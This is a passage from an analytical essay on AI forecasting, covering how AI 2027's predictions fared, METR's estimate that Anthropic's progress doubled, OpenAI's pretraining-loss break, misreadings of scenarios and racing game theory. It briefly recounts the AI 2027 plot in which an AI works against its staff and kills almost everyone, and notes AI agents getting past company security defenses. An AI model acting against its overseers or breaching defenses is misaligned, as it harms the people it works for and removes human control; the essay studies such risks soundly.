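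Some early comparisons with new data were less careful. The *AI 2027* website showed a curve of rising time horizons, and supporters pointed out when a new AI landed near it. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough idea and that the forecasting model had not produced it. After plotting simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, Lifland agreed that the curve did not represent them. A new AI landing near the curve was therefore not evidence for the model.

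### Grading the scenario

The forecasters also estimate how fast events are moving compared with the *AI 2027* scenario. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

| Item in the scenario | The forecasters' finding in August 2026 |
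|---|---|
| AI automates much coding in early 2026 | Very close |
| China's best AI is about six months behind | Roughly right: four months on the Epoch index, perhaps more in reality |
| China has 12 percent of AI computing power | Still reasonable, but poorly known |
| AI speeds up research | Well behind, partly because they lowered their estimate of the starting level |
| The leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Probably wrong, because AI agents can still get past the defenses |
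| AI matters more to the public | The largest numerical error, because the chosen survey shows no rise |
| China merges its AI projects and puts computing power first | No sign of it |

If events move at 75 percent of the scenario's speed, a stretch that takes 21 months in the scenario takes 28 months. At 60 percent, it takes 35 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent, the figure Kokotajlo prefers, or in early 2028 at 60 percent. Both dates are later than the scenario's but earlier than 2030, which had been the median for the superhuman coder given by Lifland, who helped write the scenario.

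The forecasters graded their own work. They dropped some older predictions from the August comparison and skipped the Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. Another grader could reasonably reach a different percentage.

A percentage cannot describe the Chinese project, because the project may come late or never, and calling it delayed assumes that it is on the way. The equations for AI research don't include governments. This part of the scenario came from the writers' judgment of Chinese politics, so its failure is not evidence against the equations. The failed prediction still matters a great deal for strategy, because an American official who planned for a single state project would expect to bargain with one centrally controlled program and would instead face several companies with their own plans.

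### A year of moving dates

The forecasters' dates moved four times in twelve months.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 | New equations, which gave later dates than the old model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress on coding tasks |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New ways to estimate the date |
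| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic |

The April change was based partly on measurement and partly on impression. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time for the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seemed very capable.

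The November row lists a harder milestone, which Kokotajlo had given an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all intellectual work before 2028.

If they are right, the crude model of early 2025 will have come closer to the date than its more careful successor. That would not show that its equations were right, since they left out diminishing returns and treated experiments as if they needed no chips. Both omissions make the predicted date earlier, which could have offset a third omission that makes it later.

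### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the eleven weeks METR staff spent at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, chips, staff and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

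| Basis | Speed of progress relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AI from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

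Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are missing too. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

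These gaps are especially bad for judging the models because they concern the feedback loop. The public can see that an index rose faster but has to trust METR that AI was the reason. METR deserves a good deal of trust here because it took no payment and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job at Anthropic during the period. But its guess about the 80 percent would be uncertain even if all the evidence were public.

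Anthropic's public statements were a poor substitute. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public one, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The factor mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, although catastrophic risk from them was low. A regulator who relied on the public version would have reacted late.

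### What the models had expected

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The AI Futures Project uses this figure. In August, even under the most aggressive version of its model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent. The forecasters also calculate that 1.7 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, they had found that events were behind the scenario, but that comparison used many measures instead of one.

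This is the closest any of these models has come to a proper test, because the forecast came first. If METR's central estimate is right, the model failed. If the true acceleration were 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24, and most of the mismatch with the forecast would disappear.

METR's February model does worse. With the middle values used earlier, software growth slows during 2026. Even at β = 0.3, the most favorable value in its range, total progress is only about a quarter faster by the end of the year, and most of that comes from extra chips. For effective compute to grow 1.7 times as fast without extra chips, software would have to improve about 2.1 times as fast. With α at 0.2, that takes 42 times as much labor, so AI would have to do about 98 percent of the research. METR had put the share at 25 to 50 percent in January and did not expect 99 percent until 2032.

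METR deliberately chose conservative assumptions, so an error in this direction doesn't reflect badly on its work. But it matters to an official who used the model to study a freeze on chips, because if AI labor adds much more than the equation allows, a freeze would slow research less than the model implies.

Cotra uses a similar equation but measures labor by how fast each researcher works instead of how many there are, which gives more consistent results. A person who thinks and types ten times as fast achieves more than a team of ten, so labor gets a larger exponent, about one half. To double overall progress, software has to improve two to three times as fast, which requires the square of that in labor speed-up, or 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

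The agreement is encouraging but loose. With an exponent of one third, the same calculation gives 8 to 27 before any adjustment for harder ideas. Staff have also probably exaggerated such figures in the past.

After the surprise, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate. Their median for the Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because in those runs the speed-up grows more slowly from May to November than in a typical run that matches only the November figure. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. As with the refitting of World3, the data used to select the runs can't also confirm the result. The selection also relies on an unusual few percent of the runs from a model that had just been wrong. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error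 but reached no firm conclusion.

### Other causes for the same curve

AI companies use chips for experiments as well as for training. Tadepalli thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration, and METR's finding about training would not rule that out. If so, the loop is weaker than it looks, and a limit on chips would be more effective.

Another explanation is reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in steps before answering. After METR published its findings, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced such models. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's scores show a single speedup of about the same size, but in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit a year later, which would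 also fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together.

A one-time jump without faster growth afterward is less likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that Anthropic's released models could fit such a jump, at its large Mythos model, but argues that the unreleased ones do not. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also matches the points quite well. That would leave a smaller acceleration to explain.

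### OpenAI's break

OpenAI's data offer a partly independent check. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) covers 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

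Models learn to reason mostly in a later stage of training, so the arrival of reasoning training is not an obvious explanation for this break. The break might instead reflect a pause followed by a catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Nine months at the new rate equal more than five years at the old one, so the delayed research can't fully explain the break. But the stalled years lower the old rate, which makes the new one look faster by comparison, and gw thinks OpenAI also had spare computing power to put into larger training runs. AI assistance may have contributed, but this curve can't show how much.

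Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss departs from its trend, but two indexes of what AI can do, where a break would matter most, also show none. To explain this, METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use longer answers, but they offer this only as a hypothesis.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits on loss and other measures, and stop at each one until they can monitor their AI well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and warned that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. A limit on loss alone could therefore stop a company whose AI had barely become more capable and fail to stop one whose AI had improved a great deal after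 pretraining.

### Is a backtest possible now?

In February 2026, METR doubted that anyone could backtest its model. But AI has now probably had a large effect on research for about a year. A modeler could set the parameters using data up to October 2025, freeze them, enter the company's actual staff and chips for the following year, and compare the calculated software progress with the progress observed.

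Only insiders can do this properly, because it requires yearly figures for algorithmic progress and for the chips used in experiments, and Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress. Outsiders can run the rough version above, which gives evidence against the middle settings of two models but can't show which equation is wrong. Even the full version would cover only one company for one year, during which AI assistance, reasoning training and computing power increased together.

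Data from the next year will distinguish between some of the explanations for the break. METR's trend line for Anthropic's index rises by about 29 points a year, compared with roughly 15 before the break. By October 2027, the index should gain about 29 points again if the break came from a new training method, and noticeably more if AI research is speeding itself up faster than ideas get harder to find. Forecasters could publish their numerical forecasts now, along with a substitute for the benchmarks that AI has nearly mastered.

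If the November forecasts are right, a government may not have a year to wait. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Officials could then have the backtest run confidentially, and other developers would learn nothing from it.

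## When scenarios are read as predictions

Neither *Limits* nor *AI 2027* claimed to know when the events it described would happen, yet many readers came away with a date. Journalists, campaigners and officials act on what they think a model predicts, so a misreading can matter as much as a wrong equation. Readers were partly at fault, but so were the people who wrote the titles and made the tables and graphs.

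### Caveats and conclusions

In the introduction to *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows and colleagues call their model "imperfect, oversimplified, and unfinished" and say they want to open a debate, but a page later they say they don't expect further revisions to change their broad conclusions much. Their first conclusion is that if growth continues unchanged, the most probable result is "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industry. The introduction opens with a warning that didn't come from the model. In 1969 U Thant, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, said the world had perhaps ten years to bring its problems under control.

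These statements are consistent, because someone can be sure that growth must end but not know when. *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material* defends the book on these grounds and contrasts it with Paul Ehrlich, who said in the late 1960s that "the end" would come within fifteen years. It is right about dates, but it also finds very few strong claims in the book, and "most probable" is a strong claim. The team ran World3 under various assumptions without estimating how likely each was, so the runs could not show which result was most probable.

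Early readers could not check the model. Meadows and colleagues praised formal models because anyone can inspect their assumptions, but they left the full equations to the technical report, which came out two years after *The Limits to Growth*. By then the book was famous. The publisher had ordered a second printing before publication and three more in 1972, and *American Scientist* puts total sales at 10 million copies.

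*The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, an essay on the book's influence, describes a Newsweek cover on which Uncle Sam looked into an empty horn of plenty under the headline "Running out of everything." Oil prices quadrupled between October 1973 and March 1974. This seemed to confirm the book, but the crisis was political, so it was not evidence for World3's depletion curve. Meadows and colleagues had suggested that conflict between producing and consuming countries might disrupt supplies long before depletion did.

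### Where the early dates came from

Critics later accused the book of predicting that resources would run out before 2000. In 1989, for example, Ronald Bailey wrote in *Forbes* that it had predicted the end of gold by 1981 and of petroleum by 1992. These dates come from a table of reserves, part of which reads as follows:

| Resource | Years left at constant use | Years left if use keeps growing | Years left if use keeps growing and reserves are five times as large |
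|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 22 | 49 |

Adding the middle column to 1972 gives Bailey's dates. But that column assumes that nobody finds any more of the resource and that rising prices don't reduce its use. Using the last column instead moves the dates for petroleum, copper and gas to 2020 or later. Meadows and colleagues concluded that most of the important resources would be extremely costly in 100 years if demand kept growing exponentially. In World3's standard run, more than 70 percent of all resources remain in 2000.

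Bailey therefore treated a calculation about known reserves as a forecast. The mistake was easy to make, because the book mixes several kinds of numbers. The reserve table gives years to exhaustion, the text mentions "the 7 billion people expected by the year 2000," and the graphs of the model's runs have no exact dates. A reader looking for a date would naturally take one from the table or the text.

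Supporters made the opposite mistake of treating the model as a successful prediction. The Club of Rome published Herrington's findings under a title describing World3 as the model that "forecast global collapse," and Turner asked in the title of a 2014 paper whether collapse was imminent. At a webinar for the book's fiftieth anniversary, the environmental scientist Johan Rockström praised Dennis Meadows for always emphasizing that the team had made no predictions. Rockström then said the world was still on "a pathway to disaster," according to *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*.

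The essay describes a similar change in climate research, where an extreme emissions scenario gradually became the baseline in many discussions. The later name for World3's standard run, "business as usual," also encourages reading a scenario as a prediction, because it makes a run that depends on many assumptions sound like what will happen if nobody does anything.

### A model of ideas

Edmonds and Gershenson conclude that World3 was a model of ideas, which the team presented, and its critics attacked, as if it were a predictive model. They distinguish between being exact about inference and being exact about what variables stand for. Computer code is exact about inference, since anyone who runs the same equations gets the same curves, but it may still be vague about what its variables stand for, and the exact curves can hide this. World3 calculates pollution to several digits, but no instrument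 measures a single quantity that includes both pesticides and nuclear waste.

A model of ideas can still be useful. Edmonds and Gershenson's example is the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of racial segregation. Black and white counters start at random positions on a grid, and a counter moves to an empty square if too few of its neighbors share its color. The counters end up segregated even if the required share is only 30 percent. This result refutes the assumption that segregation must come from strong prejudice, even though the grid represents no real city. Edmonds and Gershenson report that the result influenced local policy in Chicago. In the same way, World3 can refute the assumption that doubling the world's resources must prevent a collapse.

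World3's makers also wanted it to guide policy. According to American Scientist, Forrester told a congressional committee in the 1970s that curtailing investment in industry and food production would slow population growth. Reducing food production would cause certain harm for an uncertain benefit, so a legislator would need good evidence about the size of both. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique published by the research institute RAND, concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated the model's fitness as a policy tool. Calling the runs "behavior modes" instead of predictions does not answer this criticism, because policy advice depends on predicting what each option would cause.

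### Which futures get a run

Readers also draw conclusions from the set of scenarios as a whole. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that World3's scenarios implicitly rank political systems. Every path based on growth, whether capitalist or socialist, leads to collapse, and only stabilizing population, capital and pollution together avoids it. The model leaves out property, class conflict and the unequal power of states, so the limits look like a technical problem for global managers. The preprint does not claim that anyone intended this.

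The argument is persuasive about what the model omits, since a world average can't show whether rich countries should stop growing so that poor ones can continue. But the ranking also follows from the equations, in which growth uses up a fixed stock. Anyone contesting the ranking has to challenge those equations as well as the choice of runs. The Sussex group challenged them by adding steady technical improvement, and growth then continued much longer.

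*AI 2027* offers only two futures. A fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to fully automating its coding in early 2027, China steals its AI, and superintelligence follows within about a year. When staff find signs that the AI is working against them, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other they slow down for a few months, switch to a safer design and keep control.

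In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the writers thought the race ending was more likely. They added the second ending partly because a single one might make them look too confident. They also tried to write an ending with a much longer slowdown, but could not find a version that seemed politically realistic. That failure was informative, but readers of the story see only the two endings. They could easily conclude that a pause of a few months is the most anyone can hope for, when the writers had only failed to find a realistic way to write a longer one in 2027.

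### A year in the title

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Lifland told AXRP that the title was partly why people focused on the date more than the writers had expected.

Yet 2027 was nobody's median forecast when the scenario came out in April 2025. Kokotajlo gave AI an even chance of matching top experts at virtually all intellectual work by 2028, and Lifland by 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when drafting began in January 2024. On launch day, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the text to make it more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the writers kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, "and because it would be annoying to change."

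The most likely year, or mode, can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and mass protests each have a 30 percent chance of delaying AI. A story made up of the most likely events would leave out all three, but if they are independent, there is a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one happens. The AI Futures Project uses this example to explain why its median dates were later than those in its scenario. A detailed story in which nothing unexpected goes wrong will therefore probably date events too early, even if every step in it is plausible.

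When the forecasters published their new model, newspapers including The Guardian and The Independent reported that the forecasters had delayed their prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists errors in the coverage. Some articles implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with the new model's result at middle parameter values, and attributed Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo. Comparing 2027 with the new model's date for the superhuman coder, December 2031, suggests a delay of almost five years, but Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

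The forecasters admitted that they had not displayed the comparable figures prominently. They added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and made Kokotajlo's parameters the default on the model's website.

Readers also had to guess what the forecasts assumed about politics. Some of the forecasters assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, but their supplementary material implied that they had allowed for a slowdown. In mid-2026 the forecasters settled on predicting what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. An official reading one of these dates should therefore adjust for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose AI has a 50 percent chance of reaching some milestone by 2028 if nobody slows it down, and there is a 40 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out. The overall chance is then 30 percent.

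### The graph that was not the model

Alexander shared a version of the *AI 2027* website's time-horizon curve as the scenario's prediction. Kokotajlo wrote that a newly tested AI was consistent with the curve, although the forecasting model had not produced it.

titotal found further problems. The graph showed the latest AI with a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and it omitted the two oldest AIs in METR's data. Its caption stated that each doubling got 15 percent easier, whereas the model used 10 percent. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 ÷ 0.15 = 30 months in the first case and 45 in the second. The caption therefore implied a date more than a year earlier than the model's own curve.

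Lifland and Kokotajlo apologized for the graph, promised to correct it in future communications and paid titotal $500 for finding this and other mistakes. Lifland attributed the problems to a lack of polish, and nothing suggests that he or Kokotajlo meant to deceive anyone. But a graph with data points and a smooth curve looks like a test of the forecast, and people who saw it couldn't have known that it wasn't.

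The graph also raises the question of how much the scenario owed to the modeling. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that the research supplements turn a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution." Lifland, more modestly, told AXRP that the computing power forecast came early and was used directly in the story, and that the takeoff forecast helped to space out the milestones. But he said the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained what the writers already thought, because changing the story's dates would have taken too much work. Edmonds and Gershenson describe World3 similarly, as a simulation that illustrated an understanding its authors already had.

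### Precision that misleads and precision that helps

titotal's complaint is a version of an old objection to system dynamics, that putting exact numbers on poorly understood things makes them look settled. The AI Safety Camp team, which built the model of pausing AI, reports the opposite experience. Its members found more gaps in their knowledge as they worked, because they could leave an assumption vague in conversation but not in an equation. They distinguish being specific from being confident, and regard the diagram of causes as more important than the curves. Someone who disagrees with the result then has to look for the link that is missing or wrong.

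The team's defense describes well what modelers learn. To write an equation for public anger, for instance, the team had to decide whether one disaster counts as much as many small failures. But readers who see only the finished curve don't make those decisions, and they can't tell from the curve which ones were arbitrary. The defense therefore works better for people who open the model and change it than for those who see a screenshot. A diagram can also mislead, since an arrow from incidents to regulation looks the same whether it represents a strong effect or a guess.

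Lifland considered adding a prominent note that the *AI 2027* forecast relied on parameters chosen by intuition, but hesitated because lay readers might then dismiss it. A more specific note would reduce that risk by showing readers how much the result depends on a particular guess, so they wouldn't have to accept or reject the whole forecast. For example, the forecasters could have written that making each doubling 10 percent shorter than the last was a judgment, and that without it the time horizon would take 73 months instead of 37 to reach ten years.

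### When the forecast affects the race

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom* compares World3 with early models of Covid-19, which assumed that nobody would take precautions. Once such a forecast becomes public, people change their behavior, and the forecast no longer describes what they will do. If people had responded to World3 this way, it would have been a success, since the team wanted them to prevent the collapse.

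In a race, a warning can backfire. A government that reads that its rival will soon have superintelligence may try to negotiate, but it may also spend more and test less. Richardson's equations show that exaggeration is most dangerous when rivals already react strongly to each other. If two equal rivals have burden and grievance set to 1 and the strength of fear is 0.9, each settles at 10 units of arms. If alarming reports make both overestimate the other's stock by 5 percent, each settles at about 18. If they overestimate by more than 11 percent, there is no stable balance and both keep arming. But if the strength of fear is only 0.5, a 5 percent overestimate raises each stock from 2 units to 2.1.

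In the late 1950s, American forecasts that the Soviet Union would soon lead in long-range missiles became a campaign issue and helped justify a buildup. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had very few of these missiles. The buildup had other causes too, so it isn't clear how much the forecasts contributed to it.

The evidence for *AI 2027* is anecdotal. *se gyges response to ai 2027* quotes a footnote in which the writers deny hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the story does not come true. The critic se gyges thinks their assumptions would still make a good pitch to OpenAI's investors, and that the funding would speed up the race. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it doesn't identify an investment that the scenario caused. The scenario has also drawn some people into AI safety, which works in the other direction. Lifland told AXRP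 that many of them probably have a clearer picture of the threat than if they had entered the field another way.

The effect on China is even harder to judge. An article on two Chinese news platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, left every event involving China out of its timeline of the scenario, so its readers saw nothing about a race, though officials could read the original. By August 2026 the forecasters had seen no sign of the merged national project the scenario describes, which is weak evidence that the scenario did not provoke one. None of this shows whether the scenario made any company or government move faster.

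### Reporting a run

Modelers could prevent many of these misreadings by putting the condition, the probability and the date in one short sentence, so that journalists can quote all three together. Kokotajlo's view in April 2025 fits in such a sentence: "If nobody slows AI down, 2027 is the most likely single year, but there is only an even chance by 2028." Meadows and colleagues could have labeled their reserve table similarly: "Known copper reserves would last 21 years if use kept growing and nobody found more, but we expect discoveries and higher prices."

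Every public graph should come from the published code, with a caption that names whose parameters it uses. Captions should also identify any curve drawn by hand to illustrate an idea. Publishing the code with the scenario also lets critics find mistakes while people are still paying attention. titotal's critique of *AI 2027* appeared about two months after the scenario, whereas World3's equations came out two years after the book.

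Modelers should keep predictions apart from recommendations. Lifland describes the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, as at least partly a recommendation, because the American government in it acts as the writers hope it would. A reader who knows this won't mistake the scenario's treaty for a forecast. Modelers can also publish a run that uses their critics' assumptions next to one that uses their own, so that readers can see how the disagreement affects the results.

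Bets are useful because they force both sides to define what would count as being wrong. The AI Futures Project has a $100 bet with Diego Basch, who thinks there will be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028, and they have agreed on a judge.

Claims about a rival need particular care. Other researchers can check and correct the statement that China's best AI is about four months behind on the Epoch index, and perhaps further behind in reality. A forecast that China is about to win combines that measurement with guesses about its future chips, spending and politics. A modeler who publishes such a forecast should report the measurement separately and show how the result changes if China is slower than expected. Officials can then see whether the case for hurrying depends on what China has already done or on what the modeler assumes it will do.

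## Games and exercises in which rivals choose

An American official who reads that China is about to win may change plans, and China's leaders may then change theirs. Most of the models described so far leave this out. In Richardson's model, the strength of each country's reaction to the other's arms is fixed. The nations in the TNO simulation order whatever they lack, and the data center company buys the same share of new chips every year whatever the government announces. People change such rules when their expectations change. Game theory tries to capture this by working out each side's choices from its goals and what it expects the others to do. Role-playing exercises let people make the choices themselves.

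### Why a measured rule can fail

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), raised this problem for the statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. Those models implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In Lucas's counterexample, sellers see only the price in their own market. When it rises, they can't tell whether customers want more of their product or all prices are going up, so they produce a little more in either case. This gives

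output = normal output + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and people expect 2 percent inflation because it has averaged 2 percent for years. A year of 4 percent inflation then raises output by 1 percent, and an analyst with data from those years would find a dependable trade-off. But if the government aims for 4 percent every year, sellers come to expect it and output returns to normal. An erratic policy would also change b, because sellers infer less from a price rise when the general price level is unstable.

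Lucas concluded that a model can forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for comparing policies. The data center example shows how this could happen with chips. Suppose the government announces that the company must stop buying chips in two years. Under the fixed rule, capacity grows from 1,000 megawatts to 1,440 by then. A company that expects the ban might make annual purchases equal to 60 percent of its capacity instead of 40 percent, and reach 1,960 megawatts. The announcement would then have added more than a third to the capacity that the government wanted to limit.

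Lucas's objection applies to rules of behavior, not physical processes. Chips wear out at much the same rate whatever anyone expects. World3's equations for ore and soil are therefore less open to it than its assumption that a society short of food keeps buying consumer goods. Lucas also thought analysts could predict how people would respond to a simple rule that the government announced and kept to, since everyone would then expect the same policy. This is a reason to prefer a published limit on computing power to a series of unexplained decisions.

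### Two teams that can't afford to be safe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) describes a game in which teams can give up safety to gain speed. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. The AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

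In a race between two such enemies with µ at 1, where neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each has an even chance of winning if both choose a safety level of 0.9. A team that cuts its safety to 0.89 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. A win is worth about 0.9, so the team gains 0.009. It also becomes one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, so it loses 0.005. The cut leaves the team better off, and its rival has the same incentive. The gain and loss balance only when both teams are down to 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The probability of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team expects half of what it would get if both were completely safe.

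Now suppose both teams know both capabilities, and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2. An enemy prefers even a small chance of success to certain defeat, so the leader is secure only if its safety is 0.2 or less. With a lead of Δ, it can set safety as high as Δ/e without being overtaken. Two random capabilities differ by a third on average, so the winner's average safety is a third and the probability of disaster is 67 percent.

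The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster for other cases:

| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

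Adding teams usually increases the danger, except in the last two rows, where capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In those cases only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In this table, ignorance never gives a worse result than knowledge, but real companies can't easily return to it. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the first column, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now measure their own progress closely and can learn much about their rivals from public benchmarks, so the other two columns fit better.

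### More companies or more chips

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the probability that AGI leads to doom. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies makes doom more likely, because each company puts a larger share of its own resources into speed. This result agrees with most of the table above.

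Their model also has a critical market size, below which companies expect to benefit from achieving AGI and above which they race even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose success is worth 40 to the winner, every company loses 500 in a catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent. The company that achieves AGI can expect 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 500 = −14. If its rivals will build AGI anyway, a company that stays out can expect −50.

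Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom less likely if the number of companies is below the critical size, because they can then increase safety as well as speed, but more likely if the number is above it. A limit on chips would therefore delay AGI in either case, but could make it more dangerous on arrival if only a few companies were racing. An official would need to know which side of the critical size the industry is on. That depends on how much companies value winning and how likely they think doom is, and nobody has good figures for either.

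Companies in the model also have a reason to commit to caution. According to UChicago Harris, if one company does so convincingly, its competitors should slow down too. A simulation with fixed reaction rules would show this only if the modeler had written that response into the rules.

### Slowing down together

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor slowing down if their competitors did the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyzes when two companies could do this without a government to enforce it. Each company continuously chooses how fast to develop its AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Capability is a stock, as in system dynamics, but here the companies' own calculations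 determine the flow into it.

The conditions are simplest if the risk is a constant rate λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. Let α be the rate at which a company's own racing raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's racing lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. Companies that keep pace with safety research advance at speed g and face no risk. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year. If λ is smaller than this, they race. A leader that slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)α a year in profit growth, but avoids the risk until the rival catches up. If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, slowing down is worthwhile for the leader even while its rival races, and the race can't last.

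Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, g is one half, and companies discount future profits by 30 percent a year. The two thresholds are then 5 and 10 percent. The middle columns below give the value of each course in multiples of a company's current yearly profit.

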